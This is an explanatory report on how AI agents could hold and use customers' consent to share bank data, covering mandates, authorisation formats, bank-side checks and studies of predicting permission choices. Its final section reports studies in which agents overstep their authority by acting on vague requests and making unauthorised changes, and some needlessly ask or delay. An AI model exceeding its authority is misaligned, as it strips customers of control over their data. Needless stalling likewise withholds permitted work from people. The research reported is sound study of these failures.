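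Delegated consent needs limits on tasks as well. Two agents might both be restricted to the current account, but one might only be allowed to renew an existing connection while the other could offer the account to new companies. A mandate can list which of the five main things an agent may do with a permission: grant, renew, widen, narrow or withdraw it.

### A mandate for a budgeting app

Suppose the customer connects the budgeting app personally and then signs this mandate on 4 January 2027.

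| Field | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Showing the customer their household spending and forecasting their balance |
| Accounts | Current account ending 4821 |
| Data types | Balances, and transactions from the past 12 months |
| Permitted recipient | The budgeting app's company, under its current registration number |
| Duration | Up to 90 days per renewal; the mandate ends on 3 January 2028, and no permission may outlast it |
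| Onward sharing | Only with suppliers the app needs for its budgeting service |
| The agent may act alone to | Renew, if the customer has opened the app in the past 90 days; narrow the data, if the app's features still work |
| The agent must ask before it can | Widen the data; withdraw; renew when the customer hasn't opened the app |
| The agent must refuse to | Grant access to another company; accept a new purpose |
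| If the customer doesn't answer | Change nothing, and let the permission lapse on its end date |

The purpose needs its own line because a lender could use the same transactions that go into a budget to price a loan. The account number matters because "my accounts" might include one that the customer opens next year. But if the customer switches banks, the mandate won't cover the new account, and they will have to sign another mandate. South and colleagues call this kind of problem "contextual drift".

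The mandate needs an end date separate from the permission's. If the permission is renewed every 90 days, the renewals fall on 4 April, 3 July, 1 October and 30 December. A full renewal on 30 December would run until 29 March 2028, nearly three months after the agent's authority ends. Under this mandate, that renewal can last only until 3 January.

Few customers would write all this themselves. South and colleagues suggest that the customer describe the limits in ordinary language, a language model turn them into structured rules, and the customer correct and approve the result. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which covers purchases by AI agents, requires something similar. Before buying anything in the customer's absence, the agent must repeat back what it thinks they want, and the customer must approve it. The protocol bars language models from running the approval screen.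 Otherwise, an agent that had misunderstood the customer could also describe the mandate wrongly.

The customer may still miss a mistake in the mandate. South and colleagues acknowledge that people can overlook subtle translation errors and that long policies are harder to check. Most of the app users in the LSE study hadn't read their app's terms, and some people would only skim a mandate. A mandate is at least much shorter than most terms and conditions and could replace several later screens, but a mistake in it could affect every renewal for a year.

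Standard templates would help. India's account aggregator industry has a library of consent templates for particular uses, according to Finduit's *AA Industry Practices*. A template fixes some terms, such as the purpose, and sets upper limits for others, such as how long the consent lasts. With a budgeting template, a customer would only have to check the account and change any limits they disliked.

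### What existing formats can express

Many open banking systems use OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives an app limited access to an account without sharing the customer's password with it. The app requests access by listing "scopes", which are short labels such as "read transactions". These labels are simple to check but don't allow for much detail. FDX has historically defined its scopes for whole clusters of data, so an app that needed only a customer's insurance payments would probably have to request all their transactions.

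A 2023 extension, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), lets the app send a structured description instead. Each entry has a type, such as "account information", and can list the actions, data types and locations it covers. The bank can add the accounts that the customer selects when giving consent. Each API can also define its own fields, which might include purpose or onward sharing.

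An entry grants every combination of the values it lists. Suppose a customer wants to share transactions from a current account but only the balance of a savings account. If the bank applied this rule to accounts, one entry listing both accounts and both types of data would also release the savings transactions, so the app would need to send two entries, one for each account.

India's account aggregators use a standard consent record that already defines more of the fields. Unacores' *API Documentation* includes fields for the period the data covers, whether the company collects it once or repeatedly, and how often. Another field, "data life", sets how long the company may keep the data, which is often unclear after a person withdraws consent. The units for data life include "INF", which presumably means no limit.

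The Indian record gives the purpose as a code. In Unacores' *FIU Onboarding*, code 102 stands for "Customer spending patterns, budget or other reportings", which would suit the budgeting app. Software can easily compare two codes, but "other reportings" is vague enough that a company might use the code for a report to a lender.

OAuth scopes, Rich Authorization Requests and the Indian record mainly describe what a company may do with data, but a mandate also has to establish what an agent may do with permissions. South and colleagues propose three linked tokens to prove this. An ID token identifies the customer, and an agent ID token identifies the software and can list its abilities and limitations. The customer then signs a delegation token that links the two and sets out the agent's limits, when its authority expires and where to check whether the customer has revoked it.

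This table compares how well each format could record the budgeting mandate.

| Part of the mandate | OAuth scopes | Rich Authorization Requests | Indian consent record | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only what the label implies | If the API adds a field | Yes, as a code | Yes, as a summary of the goal |
| Accounts | Usually chosen separately | Yes | Yes | If its rules list them |
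| Data types | Broad groups | Yes | Yes | If its rules list them |
| Recipient | Identified separately | Identified separately | Yes | Identifies the agent; rules could list recipients |
| Duration | Set separately | If the API adds a field | Yes | Yes |
| Onward sharing | No | If the API adds a field | No documented field | If its rules cover it |
| What the agent may do with permissions | No | If the API adds a field | No | Yes, if its rules list the acts |

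The delegation token can hold the most because it leaves much of its content undefined, so two banks could both verify the customer's signature and still disagree about what "renew" allowed. The login provider that checks the tokens could also track which services a person's agents visit. South and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with digital credentials that the customer holds and shows directly to each service.

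An agent may also pass work to another agent, as in the mortgage example, where a broker's agent contacted lenders. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent reply with a structured version of the limits it has received, for the customer or the first agent to approve. The mortgage assistant could then detect that the broker's agent had treated "compare offers" as permission to apply for them.

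FDX found in April 2026 that no outside body had written technical standards specifically for AI agents that access customers' financial data through standard APIs. In the slides for its July webinar, FDX scheduled formal work to start in October and raised the possibility of an "agent-safe" version of its own API standard.

### How a bank could check a request

Payments offer a model for turning a person's intention into limits. For purchases made while the customer is absent, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the customer first sign an "open" mandate containing the limits, such as a budget. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase. The seller and the payment companies check the purchase against the relevant limits using ordinary code, not a language model.

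A bank could check a data-sharing request in much the same way:

1. Check the customer's signature on the mandate, and check that the mandate is still in force.
2. Check that the request comes from the agent the customer authorised.
3. Compare the request with the mandate, field by field.
4. Approve the request if it fits, refuse it if the mandate forbids it, and otherwise refer it to the customer.
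5. Send the agent a signed receipt with the result and the reason.

Matching words isn't enough to make this comparison. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to tell whether one arbitrary request covers more than another, because each API defines its own fields. Permission to write data might include permission to read it in one API but not in another. If a bank lists a running balance beside each transaction, an app with access only to transactions will also see the balance. The bank has to know such details about its own data. If a request contains a field the bank doesn't recognise, the standard requires the bank to refuse the request.

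When a request exceeds what the customer has allowed, the bank should be able to tell the agent exactly which permission is missing. Zehavi (2026), of Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes an error message for this in a draft standard, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. The agent could then ask the customer one specific question, such as "May the app also see your standing orders?"

AP2 requires agents to reveal only the parts of a mandate that are relevant to the purchase. If a data-sharing mandate covered accounts at three banks, the same rule would stop each bank from learning about the other two.

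Signed mandates and receipts could also help settle disputes. Google and Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent, which creates a signed record of what a customer approved. Banks and merchants could check this record without relying on another company's private logs, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. The signature would prove that the customer approved the limits, though they might still have misunderstood them.

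Unlike a payment mandate, a data-sharing mandate would have to be reusable. AP2 prevents an agent from using the same open mandate for several purchases and recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows, but the budgeting mandate has to work for four renewals over a year. A thief or a faulty agent could therefore misuse it repeatedly, so the bank would have to check at each use whether the customer had revoked it.

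The bank can't check some of the terms because it can't see when the customer last opened the app, what the app does with the data, or whether the app passes it on. A UK bank also wouldn't normally see the 90-day renewals, which apps now handle themselves. The app could check the mandate, but it benefits from finding the renewal valid. For an independent check, either the bank would have to take back part of its old role or someone else would have to do the checking.

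### Six requests under the mandate

The table below applies the budgeting mandate to six requests, each considered separately. In these examples, the agent checks each request first, and the bank then checks what it can.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal: the app asks for another 90 days on 4 April 2027, and the customer opened it a week ago | The agent approves | The account, data, recipient and purpose are unchanged, and the agent may renew for an active customer |
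| New data type: the app asks for a list of standing orders | The agent asks the customer | The mandate covers only balances and transactions, and widening needs approval |
| New recipient: a loan broker asks for the same data | The agent refuses | The mandate allows only the budgeting app, and the agent may not add companies |
| Changed purpose: the app wants to use the same transactions to target loan advertising | The agent refuses the change | Advertising isn't budgeting, and the agent may not accept a new purpose |
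| Unused connection: renewal is due on 3 July 2027, and the customer last opened the app on 28 March | The agent asks, and lets the permission lapse if there is no answer | 97 days have passed, more than the 90 the mandate allows |
| Expired mandate: the app asks to reconnect on 10 January 2028 | The agent refuses | Its authority ended on 3 January, even though nothing else has changed |

The mandate requires the agent to ask the customer before sharing the standing orders, even if it is fairly confident that the customer would agree. Past payments already appear among the transactions, but a list of standing orders also shows payments that the customer has yet to make.

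If another company bought the budgeting app, the customer would see the same app, but the data requests would come from a company with a different registration number. Under the recipient rule, the agent would have to refuse them, and the app might stop working. Some customers would want this protection, while others would be annoyed that nobody asked them. A better mandate would tell the agent to ask the customer when the app changes owner.

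The changed purpose is the hardest for the bank to catch, because the app might request the same data under the same purpose code, so the agent would have to notice the change in the app's terms. If the app required customers to accept the advertising or leave, the agent's instructions would also conflict, because it must refuse the new purpose but ask before withdrawing, and refusing would end the service. The agent should reject the new terms for now and ask the customer whether to leave.

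Under this mandate, the agent approves one of the six requests, refuses three and asks the customer about two. If the customer found that too cautious, they could let the agent add new types of data from the same account. They would get fewer questions but have less control over what the app could see.

In FDX's "keep it connected" example, this mandate would have allowed a renewal but not the request for investment accounts. The accounts, the type of data and the purpose would all have been outside its terms, regardless of what the assistant believed about the customer's goals.

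### When every question changes the purpose

A developer decides what a budgeting app is for, but a customer using a general AI assistant might ask about budgeting today, mortgages tomorrow and tax in a few months. FDX describes the assistant's purpose as "emergent" because it develops from the customer's questions, and neither the customer nor the developer can fully predict it when the customer first gives consent.

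In FDX's example, a customer lets an assistant read current account transactions for budgeting, then asks whether they are paying too much for insurance. The assistant decides it needs the full account history, including insurance payments it doesn't have permission to see. A traditional app would have to register the new use and take the customer through another consent flow, even though the customer has only asked another question in the same conversation.

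The assistant could avoid the problem by requesting all account data at the start, and FDX notes that apps with several uses may already do so. The customer would face fewer interruptions, but the limits would block very little. The insurance request, for example, would always pass the bank's check because the customer's permission would already cover all account data.

The assistant could instead ask for a narrow permission when the question comes up. For the insurance question, it might request records of 12 months of payments to insurers, collect them once and delete them after answering. The customer has just asked about insurance, so they are there to approve the request and know why the assistant is making it. India's consent record has fields for most of these limits. Restricting the request to insurers would be harder, because the bank would have to recognise which payments went to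 them.

Customers could tire of these approvals over a long conversation. FDX warns that if the official route can't handle changing needs, agents may return to screen-scraping with the customer's password. They could then see everything the customer sees, and the bank would have no mandate to check.

### The dispute over intent mandates

Another response is to let the customer authorise a broad aim, in what the industry calls an "intent mandate", and leave the agent to work out the details. The FDX recap lists intent mandates, along with purpose and time limits, as possible parts of a framework for limited delegation. They are appealing because nobody has to predict every question or approve every step.

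An early version of AP2 shows that such a mandate can leave much undecided. Its sample instruction is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The sample names no merchants or products, and it lets the agent buy without showing the customer the final basket. It requires the shoes to be refundable and sets an expiry date, but it gives no maximum price and doesn't specify the size. This may be acceptable for shoes, since the customer can return a pair they dislike, but they can't take back a year of shared transaction data in the same way.

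AP2 has since become stricter. Anyone adding a new kind of limit to the current version must specify how software should test it. The protocol's documentation also includes the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", meaning that a transaction needs proof of what the customer wanted, not just the agent's interpretation of it.

At FDX's July webinar, Agarwal objected that the meaning of an intent mandate becomes unclear over a long conversation. Suppose a customer asks how to save more, then asks about pensions and buying a house. Forty messages later, the assistant offers to "pull in what I need", and the customer replies, "Sure." The customer may be thinking of the savings account they have just discussed, while the assistant means their pension and a joint account as well. A pension provider that receives only the aim "help with savings" can't tell whose interpretation is right.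 FDX also asks how to prevent "hallucination of purpose", which presumably means an agent pursuing an aim the person never had.

Soffio replied that the conversation can stay open-ended if the industry structures the moment when a conversation turns into an action. Open banking already provides a model, in which consent covers specific purposes, data fields and permitted uses, lasts for a set duration and can be revoked. In the savings example, "Sure" would bring up a request listing the pension and the joint account. The customer could approve one and reject the other before the assistant obtained any data.

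This answers Agarwal's objection when the customer is present to read the request. An agent acting alone has to complete the fields itself, and it may record a wrong guess in precise detail. The bank could check only that the request was complete. When the customer is absent, Soffio's approach therefore also needs limits that the customer approved earlier, like those in AP2's open mandates.

The customer's intent can still guide the agent within those limits. Suppose a mandate lets the agent share current account data with any of three mortgage brokers. If the customer later mentions disliking one of them, the agent can leave that broker out, but if the customer praises a fourth broker, the agent should ask before adding it. South and colleagues similarly treat instructions in ordinary language as guidance and rely on structured rules for enforcement.

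A single record could contain both structured fields and a plain-language prompt. Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance?* gives an example for an agent that moves spare money into savings. The fields list the types of account, and the prompt tells the agent to act when the current account exceeds £5,000 and to choose the savings account with the best interest rate. Nordic APIs acknowledges that a real version would need more structured data so that banks could enforce it consistently. The £5,000 threshold would be easy to turn into a field, but the "best" rate would be harder because a higher rate might come with a year's lock-in that the customer would hate.

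Strict limits can also make an agent miss things the customer would have wanted. Suppose a good mortgage offer closes on Friday, the broker needs savings data that the mandate doesn't cover, and the customer is on a long flight. The agent has to miss the offer, even if the customer would almost certainly have said yes. A mandate could make an exception for cases like this, but an agent could use it safely only if it was good at predicting the customer's answer.

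## How well can an agent predict what a person would permit?

An agent that could reliably predict the customer's answer could share the savings data during the flight and save the mortgage offer. In the main study of AI agents so far, a model matched people's permission decisions 85% of the time, but only a quarter of its predictions were high-confidence. Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be, and for new financial data it usually isn't. People also approve requests they would turn down if they knew more, so even an agent that predicted their answers perfectly could share too much.

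### Early work on phones

Researchers first tried to predict permissions on phones, where apps ask to use things such as the camera or the owner's location. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) modelled Android users' decisions in a field study and proposed software that would work out when to interrupt them to ask. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) described a model that learned from each owner's earlier decisions and from what the phone was doing at the time. The model was right 97% of the time, compared with 85% for the usual method of asking once and reusing the answer.

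One of the best predictors of whether a person would permit a request was whether the requesting app was visible on the screen. That is little help in open banking, where apps routinely collect data in the background. Phones also have a short list of permissions, whereas an agent may have to decide about kinds of data it has never encountered.

### A model that learns from past choices

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 adults in the US, two of whom gave invalid responses, to imagine training a future personal assistant. Each participant considered 20 tasks, such as retrieving last year's tax details. For each type of data the assistant requested, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion, with the assistant asking again next time.

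The researchers then built a model with two parts. One was a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which received a person's past choices, age range, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy. The other used collaborative filtering, a technique common in shopping recommendations, to find people who had made similar choices. If two participants had agreed about health and travel data, one's refusal to share a bank statement would count as evidence that the other would refuse too. The language model made the final prediction, using this evidence when it was strong.

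With all the available history, the model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its precision was 92.8%, so the person would have refused about seven of every 100 permissions it granted. Its recall was 85.2%, so it wrongly refused about 15 of every 100 requests the person would have granted.

When the agent had none of a person's past choices, its predictions were 66.9% accurate. Adding choices from one to four past tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and further history helped less. The ranges in this table overlap because the researchers used a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each person's history.

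| Past tasks the model could learn from | Precision | Recall | Share of unwanted requests it granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 65.7% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 87.6% | 79.1% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 90.0% | 83.6% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 91.1% | 84.7% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 15.2% |

One task could involve several types of data, and the 181 participants in the final test each made about 42 usable choices on average. Someone who has connected four apps to their bank in two years gives an agent much less to learn from.

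### What the accuracy figures leave out

People approved 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so software that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the model was when it had no history. But that software would also have granted every request that people wanted to refuse, so for consent, the last column of the table matters more than overall accuracy.

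Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy for the predictions in which the model was most confident. These covered only 25.9% of the requests, so an agent that acted on them alone would leave the person to decide the other 74.1%.

The test excluded every "ask me next time" answer. These made up more than half of the answers across the study and about 62% of those for the banking tool. The model therefore predicted only decisions that people had been willing to settle in advance. In the other cases, people had said they wanted to be asked, so an agent that predicts a yes and goes ahead ignores that wish, even if they would have agreed.

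Finance was one of the harder subjects. The model's accuracy there was 81.5%, and it refused 28.3% of the finance requests that people would have granted. For payment method details, it was right only 59.1% of the time. Accuracy also varied between people. The model made no errors for 12.7% of participants, but for one participant it was right just 49% of the time. That person was generally willing to share health and travel data but tended to refuse requests about finance, shopping and social life. An agent that generalized from their sharing of fitness data would wrongly expect them to share pension data.

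### When the assistant asked for too much

In five of the 20 tasks, the assistant imitated an agent's mistakes by requesting some data it didn't need. The share of participants who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, while the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes. But participants may have refused only the unnecessary items, without trusting the assistant any less.

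Still, 97.0% of participants shared data at least once that the task didn't require. When they wrongly believed that the assistant needed something, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were especially likely to overshare data that seemed harmless but had an unclear purpose. For example, they unnecessarily shared the name of a workspace in the office chat program Slack in 88.9% of cases.

Participants were more careful with sensitive data, and sometimes withheld information the task needed. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases, passport information in 54.0% and a child's name in 65.1%. Bank transactions may fall between the sensitive and less sensitive groups, because a list of purchases looks less sensitive than an account number but can reveal an illness or a religion.

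### Newer models and unfamiliar people

More powerful language models do not seem to be enough to predict people's choices accurately. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, descriptions of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, but none of those people's past decisions. On Wu's team's data about AI agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right answer out of four 42.7% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 54.0%, but this comparison is unfair to Gemini because that method uses the participants' answers.

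Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. People's general attitudes to privacy were often a worse guide than their experience with AI, and frequent users of AI were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share. Newer models have appeared since, but even a better model would lack facts about a person that nobody has given it.

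Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, used the same data on AI agents for a stricter test, predicting whether someone new would let the assistant share something automatically. They counted both "ask me" answers as a no, trained their model on 150 participants and 500 AI-generated ones, and tested it on 51 other participants. Its AUC was 0.68. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a permission someone granted above one that wasn't granted, so guessing scores 0.5. The same design had scored 0.77 on AI-generated people and 0.90 on simulated data, so developers who test an agent only on artificial customers may expect too much of it.

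An agent can predict what a person would permit better from their past decisions than from descriptions of them. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz (2026) turned each person's past decisions into a short written profile. Predictions based on these profiles were up to 87% accurate and beat those of a model that knew nothing about the individual by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

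A more cautious approach limits what the agent may infer. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the agent decides only when an earlier decision logically settles the new one, and otherwise asks the person. Someone who gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account has in effect agreed to give it part of the number for the same purpose. By this logic, a customer who lets a budgeting app see 12 months of transactions has also agreed to let it see six, but the agent would still have to ask before sharing their investment accounts.

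This method cut errors in judging approvals by up to 40.6% compared with showing a language model the past decisions as examples, as measured by a score that combines precision and recall. It still relies on a language model to rank data by sensitivity, and customers might disagree about whether a savings balance is more private than a list of purchases.

Most of this work uses answers to imagined requests, which may differ from what people do. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* They asked 307 people in the UK and US about phone permissions, and some of them also reported the settings on their own phones. Of the 472 permissions in the study that these people had granted on their phones, they also allowed 77% in their answers, well above the 40% of such requests that participants allowed overall. The comparison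 couldn't cover refusals, because Android doesn't distinguish them from permissions that an app has never requested.

People don't always make the choices they said they would. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands. Among those who approved or denied every action themselves, the results matched the preferences they had stated beforehand only about 75% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be random, and an agent couldn't predict that part however much data it had.

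### When to grant, refuse or ask

Since no prediction is certain, the agent has to consider both how likely a mistake is and how large a loss it would cause. Let *p* be the chance that the person would approve a request. Let *G* be the loss from granting a request they would have refused, *R* the loss from refusing one they would have approved, and *A* the loss from asking them.

Granting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*G*. Refusing has an expected loss of *pR*, and asking has a loss of *A* whatever the answer. The agent should choose the option with the smallest expected loss, so it should ask when both (1 − *p*)*G* and *pR* are greater than *A*.

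Suppose a wrong grant is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, because the person can't take shared data back, and asking is half as bad as a wrong refusal. Then *G* = 20, *R* = 1 and *A* = 0.5. The agent grants consent when *p* is above 1 − *A*/*G*, which is 0.975, refuses when *p* is below *A*/*R*, which is 0.5, and asks the person when *p* is in between.

| Chance of approval | Average cost of granting | Average cost of refusing | Cost of asking | Best choice |
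|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Grant |
| 0.93 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.60 | 8.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.30 | 14.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Refuse |

The second row is close to the 92.8% precision that Wu and colleagues achieved. With these costs, an agent that was right about 93% of its grants would do better to ask each time, unless it could identify a smaller group of requests that were safer to grant.

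The harm from a wrong decision depends on the request. If an app that prevents overdrafts needs its consent renewed, a wrong refusal might do 5 units of harm, because the customer could face a charge, and a wrong grant only 2, because the company already has most of the data. The agent should then grant the request if the probability that the customer would permit it is above 0.75, and refuse only if it is below 0.1. For investment accounts, a wrong grant might do 50 units of harm, so the threshold for granting would rise to 0.99.

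If the agent can't reach the person, it has to choose between granting and refusing consent. Granting then does less expected harm when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *R*), or about 0.95 with the original values of *G* and *R*. For the customer on the flight, losing the mortgage offer might be as bad as having their savings data shared against their wishes. In that case, the agent should share the data if the customer is more likely than not to approve. Many customers would want a stricter test, which they could set in the mandate before they left.

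If a budgeting app runs the agent and chooses these numbers, it has a reason to set a low value for the harm of a wrong grant and a high value for the burden of a question, so the customer should be able to see and change the settings. The formula also assumes that every question is equally burdensome and every answer is correct, which is less realistic when the agent asks often.

### How accurate the probabilities have to be

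The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that people would approve about 98% of the requests it rates at 98%. Small errors near the top of the scale can lead the agent to grant requests when it should ask. If people would really approve only 94% of those requests, the agent would still grant them, expecting an average cost of 0.4, but the true average would be 1.2, more than twice the cost of asking.

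Language models don't always provide usable probabilities. Groschupp and colleagues compared two models' confidence in their decisions with the share of people who had decided the same way. GPT-4o's confidence correlated moderately with that share (0.51). GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 97% but did not correlate significantly with it.

They also tried unequal thresholds, letting GPT-4o allow access only at 100% confidence but refuse it at 50%. The model decided 64.3% of the requests and made no wrong grants, but 30% of its decisions were wrong refusals. With the example costs, the total for 100 requests would be about 37, compared with 50 for asking every time. However, the researchers measured this on the same data they used to explore the thresholds, and one wrong grant in every 100 new requests would more than cancel the saving.

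Few customers make enough decisions about their bank data for a developer to check an agent's calibration on one customer alone. The agent would have to make about 120 independent grants without a mistake before the developer could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 2.5%. The developer would have to combine decisions from many customers, and should check financial data separately, since good results on music and fitness data could hide bad ones on pensions. Even then, an average could hide customers whose choices the model predicts badly.

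### Would people stand by what they approve?

All these models learn to predict what people approve. Many people approve data sharing without reading the terms, so they may approve requests they would refuse if they understood them. An agent trained on their decisions would repeat their mistakes, and those mistakes would count as correct predictions in a test that compares the agent with more decisions of the same kind.

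The phone study gives the clearest evidence of a gap. Participants allowed 45% of the requests that had no apparent benefit or were unrelated to the app's purpose. Groschupp and colleagues then showed people the decisions GPT-4o had made for them, with an explanation for each. In 611 cases, the model's decision differed from the person's initial one. After reading the explanations, people preferred the model's decision in 48.6% of these cases and their own in 42.1%. They were unsure about the rest. People were more likely to change their minds when they had first allowed access (59.8%) than when they had denied it (27.3%).

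The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell good reasons from persuasive ones. People switched more often in one direction than the other, which suggests that they weren't just deferring to the model, since deference would have led to about as many switches each way. However, cautious advice may sound more responsible even when it is wrong. A better test would give some people a strong argument for granting a request and others an equally strong argument for refusing it, then ask them all again a month later. If their answers depended mainly on which argument they had read, the arguments would have changed their preferences rather than revealed what they already wanted.

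The decision rule can give very different results depending on whether the agent predicts what a person would approve or what they would approve if informed. Suppose there is a 98% chance that someone would approve a request, but only an 80% chance that they would still agree after learning what the company does with the data. Using the first figure, the agent would grant the request with an expected loss of 0.4. Using the second, the expected loss would be 4.

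Relying on clicks is still defensible, because a click records something the person did. Somebody else has to work out what their informed choice would have been, and whoever writes the explanation can influence the result. People are also entitled to share data for reasons that others find poor. In the simulated day, 35% of the participants who decided on every action accepted the agent's offer to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, which was not part of its task. Yan therefore separates what a task requires from what a person prefers. Some of those who accepted may have been careless and others glad of the help, and an agent that saw only their approval couldn't tell them apart.

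### Learning from corrected and explained choices

The most promising way to improve an agent's predictions is to give it better examples, starting with choices that people have reconsidered. Groschupp and colleagues took a step towards this by giving the model eight of a person's decisions and any specific written feedback that person had offered on the model's decisions. For the 71 people with usable feedback, the model's agreement with their choices rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Wrong grants fell by 9.0 points and wrong refusals rose by 7.6, so the feedback mainly made the model more cautious.

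The researchers measured agreement with people's original decisions. If someone's feedback showed that they regretted allowing access, a model that learned from it would be marked wrong for refusing the next similar request. To find out whether such feedback helps, researchers would need to test the model on a separate set of decisions that people had also reconsidered.

Reasons can help too, because they indicate how far a choice extends. Suppose a customer refuses to share investment accounts with a budgeting app. If the reason is "I don't use the tax feature", they might agree once they start using it. If it is "I don't want this company to know what I own", they would probably refuse to share their pension as well. The agent couldn't infer which reason applies from the refusal alone. People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so the agent should check stated reasons against later choices.

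An agent could also give more weight to choices the person thought about, such as revoking a connection or reapproving it after reading how the company uses the data, and ignore approvals the agent gave on the person's behalf.

Even good examples become less representative once the agent starts deciding for itself. The person then answers only the difficult requests, so the agent may never learn which of its confident decisions were wrong. In the mathematical analysis by Cui and colleagues, the limit on a model's error includes a term for the difference between the decisions it can observe and the ones it can't, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove that term. The agent could reduce the difference by sometimes asking about requests it would otherwise decide alone. If it expected to grant 40 requests a year and asked about a random one in ten, the person would answer only four extra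 questions.

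## How do agents come to exceed what was intended?

An agent can predict a person's wishes well and still share more than they wanted, because it guesses at an unclear instruction or something it reads misleads it. In tests from 2026, agents often acted on vague requests without asking, and one accepted most of the manipulative privacy pop-ups. The best models have become much better at resisting hostile text in web pages. A program outside the model can block many of these mistakes, but only where someone has set a limit the program can check.

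### Guessing what an instruction means

Suppose a customer with two budgeting apps tells an agent to disconnect "the old one". The customer connected one app years ago and hasn't opened the other for months. The agent should ask which they mean, but it can instead pick the app that seems more likely, disconnect it and report that the job is done.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents guess like this. The researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject line. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of those the user had authorised.

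The models had instructions to ask about ambiguous requests, but they made a change before asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks. The rate was 10.6% when the item stood alone and 76.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings. Bank permissions are probably closer to the second kind, because one connection can appear in the app, at the bank and at the company that links them.

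When the request was clear, the models still made an unauthorised change in 8.4% of runs. Often they added something that looked helpful, such as a comment on an internal ticket after replying to a customer. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The leading companies have since released newer models, and the researchers built a trap into every task, so the results are a better guide to where agents go wrong than to how often in ordinary use.

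Agents don't seem to become much more careful when a mistake would be serious. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software maintenance tasks, varying how clearly each version stated the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay within a test system or spread through a live one. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. These rates are high partly because only two of the 32 versions fully specified both the action and the target. Signs of irreversible damage barely reduced how often the agents went ahead, which matters more for data sharing than the overall rates do.

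Telling agents the limits of their authority helps keep them within it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless coding tasks with and without a paragraph setting out what the user had authorised. In the paired tasks, Claude Code exceeded its authority at a rate of 17.1% without the paragraph and never did so with it.

The software around the model can matter even more. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.51% of runs on harmless tasks, but its method adjusts the tasks to provoke overreach.

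Some agents also ask when they don't need to. In examples from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 carried out one irreversible action while putting off two others, and elsewhere delayed a harmless task by asking an unnecessary question. *AM-Bench* (2026) recommends that the software around the model support specific questions before any action that depends on something the user hasn't settled.

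For data sharing, a bank or a separate program could enforce part of this by rejecting any request that doesn't name an account, a recipient and an end date. Customers would have to answer more questions. The check also wouldn't detect a request that named the wrong app, so the agent could still disconnect the wrong one for the customer with two budgeting apps.

### Widening access in small steps

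Suppose a budgeting app asks for a customer's balances, then their transactions, savings, investments and pension. An agent that compares each request with what the app can already see will judge each one to be a small addition. But if a customer who has accepted all the earlier requests has a 90% chance of accepting the next, the chance that they would accept all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An agent that approved each request because the customer was 90% likely to accept it would therefore end up with an arrangement that about two in five customers would have refused at some point.

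Access can also grow without any new permission. In one of FDX's examples, an agent with access to a current account starts requesting data every five minutes instead of once a day, and downloads the full transaction history each time. It makes 288 requests a day, all within its scope, but together they look like data harvesting. A bank that checks requests one at a time may miss this. If it limits the number of requests instead, it may interrupt an agent with a good reason for a burst of them, such as preparing a mortgage application.

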